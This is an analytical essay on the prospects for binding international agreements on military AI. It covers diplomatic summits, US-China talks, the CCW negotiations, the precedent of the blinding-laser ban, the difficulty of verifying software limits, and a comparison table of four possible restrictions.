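The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China supported the "call to action" at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint", but China did not. At the summit in Spain in early 2026, only about 35 countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a summary of an article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, attributes the drop in support to worsening relations between governments, including among NATO allies.

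The fall in support for the summit documents matters because they were supposed to be easy to agree on. They contain no inspections or penalties, and a government can ignore them without breaking the law. One argument for voluntary rules, which the United States repeated in Geneva, is that states can adopt them quickly. But support for these documents shrank while armed forces adopted AI faster.

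### Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has made no comparable public promise.

The agreement is an early restriction, but it required neither side to give up anything it was known to want, and neither can check what software the other has connected to its missiles.

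Before Xi met President Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, American officials had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two official accounts of the meeting. The Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could continue their dialogue. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

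Lonergan does not consider this arms control, because it limits neither country's AI and has no verification or enforcement. It is closer to a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an example. Such a channel could help if an AI system caused an accident in a crisis, as long as someone answered and the other side believed the explanation.

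During the week of the Geneva conference, the United States said that Trump and Xi had again discussed human control, this time over autonomous weapons, but it still refused to commit to a binding treaty.

### Has the fighting changed governments' minds?

In 2013, campaigners could not point to any victims of military AI. By 2026, diplomats could point to wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran, and Brazil's delegate told the Geneva conference that "these are not weapons of the future". Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to UN figures quoted by NPR.

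Most of these victims' cases are poor evidence for a treaty on autonomous weapons, though, because people were steering the drones. ABC News reports that even activists say drones that strike independently are deployed only in "select instances".

The bombing of the primary school in Minab in February 2026, apparently the result of outdated intelligence, raises the same problem. There is no public proof that AI selected the school, but even if Maven had suggested it, the experts' definition would exclude the attack if officers then chose the target and the time of the strike. A rule that could have prevented the bombing would have to cover how staff check targets and how old their data may be, and the CCW talks are not about that.

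Support for negotiations grew during these wars, from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 in early 2026 and 98 that November. The timing suggests the wars may have contributed, but the campaign was also recruiting governments throughout this period, and many of the states that joined have no autonomous weapons to give up. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want autonomous weapons, was among the countries the Guardian described as willing to consider a protocol.

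The governments that could block a treaty either became less willing to accept one or kept their positions. Russia has fought with drones for more than four years and still opposes negotiations. The United States used AI heavily in Iran and asked for non-binding guidelines in Geneva. The majority may have a stronger argument because of the wars, but the main military powers have also seen what they would be restricting.

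### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The usual model is the treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. In October 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW's Third Review Conference to start negotiating a binding instrument, a request recorded in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. Four of those six were among the seven countries that asked for a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2026.

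The 2006 conference refused, and Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately. They began in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate one within 15 months. The CCW continued its own talks on a weaker protocol until they collapsed in 2011. Governments could therefore start a separate process without leaving the expert group.

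Stop Killer Robots (2026) also points to a route inside the convention, Article 8, under which any member can propose a new protocol and a majority, at least 65 of the 128, can convene a conference open to all states. Russia could not block the start of these negotiations, but it might still block their outcome, because Article 8 says new protocols are adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. As a third option, the General Assembly could call a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

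The main objection to a treaty is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine more of them in 2023. Lithuania, worried about Russia, left the treaty in 2025. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but none of the neighbours it worries about.

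Staying in the CCW doesn't solve this problem either. Members can decline to join any new protocol, and the protocol on blinding lasers has 17 fewer member states than the convention itself. Consensus gives Russia and the United States control over the text without obliging them to accept the result, though they would be more likely to accept a text they had helped to write.

The cluster munitions treaty has still had some effect. Its members have destroyed nearly 180 million bomblets, and the last American manufacturer stopped making the weapons in 2016, partly because of political pressure. Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons can hope for a similar effect, especially among the many middle-sized countries that build or import drones. But cluster munitions could be counted and destroyed, whereas a country that gave up autonomous weapons could keep the same drones and change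 only their software.

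## Does slow adoption make a binding agreement on military AI easier to reach?

Slow adoption makes a binding agreement a little easier to reach, mainly for weapons that need new hardware. Armed forces that have adopted little AI have less to give up, but most of them still want AI. Slow adoption also doesn't make it easier to check what a rival's software does.

### The case for acting now

The argument that slow adoption makes agreement easier is that armed forces would have little to give up. Those that have been slow to adopt AI have few programmes, trained units or war plans that depend on it. Their governments can therefore agree today to limits that they will refuse once AI is part of how they fight.

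Wan and colleagues at Uppsala University make a version of this argument, that there may be a window to act before autonomous systems become "so embedded in military doctrine" that no state can risk limiting them. They don't mention slow adoption by name, but their window lasts only while adoption is incomplete. They also doubt that the opportunity will arise by itself, because the major inspection treaties of the late Cold War depended on mutual trust that has since collapsed.

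Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, applies the same reasoning to the US Congress. Once the Pentagon starts buying a system, the programme gains supporters, commanders come to depend on it, and the services rewrite their doctrine to suit it. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence, while Congress can still make this a condition of fielding new weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes another initiative, whose organisers want governments and AI companies to act before "today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

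The argument has some historical support. Watts finds that undeployed weapons have been "somewhat tolerant" of regulation, but calls the connection tenuous. States restricted landmines and cluster munitions after deploying them widely, and they seldom develop weapons that obviously break the laws of war.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that governments with few commitments to military AI would find limits easy to accept. A ban makes a government give up both the weapons it has already built and the benefits it expected from future ones. Slow adoption means it has fewer weapons to scrap, but doesn't reduce the future benefits it would lose.

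Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 3 by scrapping its few autonomous weapons and expects future ones to be worth 20. It would lose 23 from a ban today. In five years, after its army has reorganised around these weapons, it would lose 10 by scrapping them and 30 in total from a ban. In return, its rivals would give up the same weapons. If the government values their restraint at 25, it will accept a ban now but refuse one later, which fits the window argument. At 15 it will refuse both times, and at 35 it will accept both times. Timing matters only for governments that value their rivals' restraint at between 23 and 30. Russia and the United States both resisted a binding mandate in Geneva in November 2026, which suggests that they value it at less than 23.

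Waiting could even reduce what a state gives up by accepting a ban. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing" before they have much experience of it. They expect opinions to become more realistic as armed forces field it. If the expected value of future weapons fell from 20 to 8, a state that accepted a ban in five years would give up 18 instead of 23, though its rivals' restraint would probably be worth less too. Lamberth and Scharre don't recommend waiting, because they warn that weapons already in service may be harder to regulate.

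Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the right time for formal limits "may not be now" because governments are still working out what they want from AI. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, such as governments telling each other about military AI research.

### Slow armies, fast software

Militaries can be slow to adopt technology that already works. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of early laser-guided bombs, which were technically viable well before American forces used them widely. Long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine delayed their adoption. Companies keep improving AI for civilian customers regardless of what militaries buy, so a military that has adopted very little AI may still have much more available to it.

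Software can also spread through an armed force quickly. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its internal generative AI platform, 54 days after the order to build it. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), the platform had 1.7 million active users about six months later, more than 42% of the defence workforce. In May 2026 Google released its model Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works for the Google division that helped supply the platform, which helps explain the essay's enthusiastic tone. Much of the activity was office work, such as processing documents, and is weak evidence of how fast an army could field a new weapon.

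Those who think there is still time for an agreement can reply that weapons spread much more slowly than chatbots. Steckler points out that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Even after the Pentagon spent 18 months removing barriers to AI that it could lift without a change in the law, an article in War on the Rocks warned that adoption could stay confined to a handful of offices without more staff and infrastructure.

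The delay therefore gives diplomats useful time to deal with drones, which have to be manufactured, but much less time to deal with hacking agents and targeting software. By the time the CCW's expert group reports in 2028, armed forces will have been able to replace the models in that software several times.

### Reluctant or merely late?

Whether slow adoption makes an agreement easier depends on why an armed force is slow. In 1995 the Pentagon had no doctrine for using blinding lasers, and senior officials saw no need for them. With AI, senior officials regard the delay as a failure. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the department has historically deployed too little AI and must now integrate it rapidly. A government trying this hard to catch up will not see its late start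 as a reason to stop.

A state that has widely adopted military AI could still give up a particular use of it. The Pentagon has kept its rule that people must control decisions to launch nuclear weapons while pushing AI into almost everything else. When states banned lasers designed to blind, they kept nearly all their military lasers. This is the best reply to the objection, but it means that the time for reaching an agreement differs for each use of AI, and may already have passed for some.

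Unequal speed also makes an agreement harder to reach, because the country that is ahead has a reason to refuse. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China supports AI arms control because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. They expect China would cheat while American courts made American companies obey. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

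A country that leads in a military technology may be more willing to accept a ban if it expects to lose its lead. Experts at a 1991 Red Cross meeting on lasers predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch credits this reasoning with helping to persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key AI technologies will last only five to ten years. They also note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025 that was good enough for many tasks.

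But a short lead in AI could also be a reason to hurry. Mark Daley considers this possibility in *Proving the Negative* (2026), a study of how the United States and China might monitor each other's AI. If a large enough lead brought a lasting advantage, the country in front would have no reason to join any scheme, even one that only gave its rival warning. Each country might also refuse a different limit, because the United States has better models while China makes most of the world's small drones.

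War can also remove much of what slows adoption, as it has in Ukraine. A treaty that holds in peacetime partly because armies are slow to adopt the weapons could therefore fail in wartime, when they need them most.

Some of the delay would remain, so a treaty that stopped armies from preparing in peacetime would still matter in the first months of a war. Armies would object to it for the same reason. Steckler tells the Pentagon to prepare now because it may be too late once a major war has begun. Fear of war alone can lead a government to reconsider a weapons treaty. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* notes that several eastern European countries have taken steps to leave, or are considering leaving, the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

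### The argument over blinding lasers

In November 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged CCW governments to follow the example of the ban on blinding lasers. It found five similarities between those lasers and fully autonomous weapons. Both offended the public conscience, threatened civilians and were likely to spread. In both cases, governments disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited the weapon, and some worried that a ban would hold back useful technology.

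The appeal to conscience has a legal basis in the Martens Clause of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still gives people the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Supporters of the laser ban used this language in 1995. The warnings about proliferation were also similar. The Red Cross had said that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and in 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

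The point about useful technology has the best evidence. Sweden assured other governments that it did not intend to deny anyone laser technology, and that its own forces would not accept that either. Since the ban on blinding lasers, armies have kept using lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons to similarly exempt self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones.

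Human Rights Watch also admitted two differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are a broad class rather than a single type of weapon, and they might revolutionise warfare, which lasers would not have changed much. Human Rights Watch concluded that this made a ban more urgent.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) disagreed the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She combined her own study of past bans with Watts's to produce twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armed forces were already using such weapons, which can react faster than people and go where a soldier would not survive. States that gave up blinding lasers, by contrast, knew exactly what they were losing and could still dazzle an enemy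 temporarily. Crootof thought autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had tried and failed to ban.

Watts's findings about weapons in general support the same conclusion. States have been especially reluctant to restrict new means of reaching an enemy, such as aircraft and submarines, and attempts to ban weapons that threatened to upset the military balance have nearly always failed. Autonomous drones could both give states a new way to reach an enemy and upset that balance, because they can reach targets that jamming protects from piloted drones.

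Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than lasers. Under common definitions, they include radar-homing missiles, some anti-armour weapons, ships' automatic defences and many loitering munitions, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Banning all of these would take away weapons that armed forces have relied on for decades. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a narrower class, lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. That could exclude older systems that follow fixed rules, but governments would then have to agree on what counts as AI.

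Human Rights Watch made a good case that a ban was needed, but Crootof argued more convincingly that states were unlikely to accept one. A weapon's potential to revolutionise war strengthens the case for banning it but also makes armies want it more. Eleven years of talks without a ban support Crootof's prediction, although they don't show which of the twelve conditions mattered.

States can regulate a weapon without banning it, as they have with nuclear weapons. Crootof suggested a framework treaty on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Watts finds that states sometimes accept limits on how they use a widely deployed weapon when they would refuse a ban. Breadth is also less of a problem than it was, because most supporters of a treaty now want to prohibit only some autonomous weapons.

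In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that a "ban or bust" mentality hides other options. He writes that some officials would accept political declarations or guidance on existing law as a step towards firmer rules, while others fear that modest measures would use up the chance for a real treaty.

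### Inspecting something that can change overnight

A programmer can turn a drone that needs its pilot's approval to attack into an autonomous weapon by removing that requirement. An inspector who examined the drone the day before the change would have found nothing wrong.

Nuclear inspectors can usually measure something physical. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that every expert would accept.

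Lamberth and Scharre discuss four ways to check compliance. One is for inspectors to examine the software itself. To guard against changes after they leave, inspectors could install devices that report every update, or the parties could build the permitted code into chips that nobody can rewrite. But a report of new software on the eve of a conflict might look like cheating even if the army had only fixed a fault.

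States could instead limit features that anyone can see. A treaty might ban all small armed drones, whatever software they use. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only those carrying nuclear warheads. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but armies would also have to give up their remotely piloted drones, which Ukraine could hardly agree to do.

The parties could also regulate behaviour, for example how an autonomous warship approaches other vessels. Other navies could see whether the ship's approach complied with the rules, though a software update could change its behaviour in minutes.

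The last possibility is to control computing power. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes it relatively easy to detect. A finished model needs far less computing power to run, and it can leak or be copied. Developers released open equivalents of the leading models GPT-3 and DALL·E within 15 months. Controlling computing power would also do little about a drone that runs a small targeting model on a cheap processor.

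Even complete access would not settle whether a person was really in control. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that tired or hurried operators tend to accept whatever the machine recommends. A log could record that an officer waited five seconds before pressing a button, but not whether the officer had thought about the target.

Governments could accept some doubt about compliance, as they have in other treaties, but they would have to agree on how much. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley uses this history to warn anyone designing limits on AI.

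Daley gives the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs and let a joint body check the records. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies here, since records that reassure a rival can also reveal secrets. If the two sides hide those secrets, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use that doubt to demand more inspection. Better AI analysis would not necessarily help, because it could find more violations but also extract more secrets from the same records.

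Daley chose an agreement that would give warning without limiting anything, and assumed that both countries wanted it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to monitor, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves.

Dodge and Hochberg object to the whole idea. In their view AI is an industrial capability and not a class of weapon, so treaties that count and cap weapons can't control it. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email campaign at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would find no change in what the country owns. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of their article containing this argument, working from their ideas.)

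This is a strong objection to a treaty covering all military AI. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar point when they compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But those states restricted particular industrial products, including gas shells and expanding bullets. Some of those bans failed because armies wanted the weapons, not because nobody could define them.

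Dodge and Hochberg also rely on physical control. To deny China advanced chips, the United States has to know where the chips go, and Daley's scheme would need the same information. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls have gaps, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

### Four possible limits

The chances of agreement depend on what a treaty would restrict. The table compares four possible limits as of late 2026. The ratings are rough judgements, and slow adoption directly affects only the maturity rating.

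| Possible limit | Maturity of the restricted use | Military value | Ease of definition | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People must decide on any nuclear launch | Possible to build; none known | Low for most states | Good | Very poor |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Early; little used | High | Moderate | Poor |
| No autonomous cyberattacks | In use for spying; military use secret | High | Poor | Very poor |
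| Limits on decision support for targeting | Mature | High | Poor for a ban, better for rules on use | Very poor |

A government gains little by letting software launch its nuclear missiles and risks starting a war by mistake. The main exception is a country that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. A rule against letting software launch nuclear weapons is short and clear, but it doesn't cover software that influences the decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to link its command systems, in which AI helps sort incoming information, includes nuclear command and control. Lamberth and Scharre think countries probably could not observe whether their rivals were keeping the rule. This matters less than it would for other limits because most governments have their own reasons to keep this one, though that also means a treaty might change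 very little.

Weapons that target people are the best case for the window argument, because armies have few of them and have not yet built their plans around them. But the weapons' military value is already clear. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent. A drone that must wait for a pilot's approval is of little use there. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest military argument for autonomy, but adds that nobody can recall the weapon if it makes a mistake.

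The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed". That line is hard to write into a treaty. A drone that attacks trucks will kill their drivers, so the treaty would have to define whether it targets people. The treaty could follow the laser protocol in judging weapons by what their designers intended, and ban those built to recognise and attack human beings. Investigators might find evidence of that intent in a captured drone's software. They would still struggle to show that nobody had approved a particular attack, and an army could add the forbidden software after a war began.

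Autonomous cyberattack is harder to define because attackers and defenders use the same tools. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The same list could help a defender repair the flaws or an attacker break in. Sabotage also often begins the same way as spying, which few governments would give up. It would be easier to write a rule about targets, such as a promise not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems.

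Compliance with either kind of rule would be hard to verify. At the peak of the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude often sent several requests a second. A victim can tell from that speed that a machine is at work, but not which government is behind it or how closely a person is supervising it.

It is too late to ban AI decision support, because the US military already relies on Maven. A ban would also be hard to define, since even an ordinary digital map can help an officer choose a target. Rules on use, such as a limit on how old targeting data may be, are more realistic. A Military Times investigation cited by Wan and colleagues linked the school bombing in Minab to old data in Maven, so such a limit might have prevented it. Other countries could not check compliance without seeing target lists and classified records, so they would have to rely on each armed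 force to investigate its own mistakes and publish its findings.
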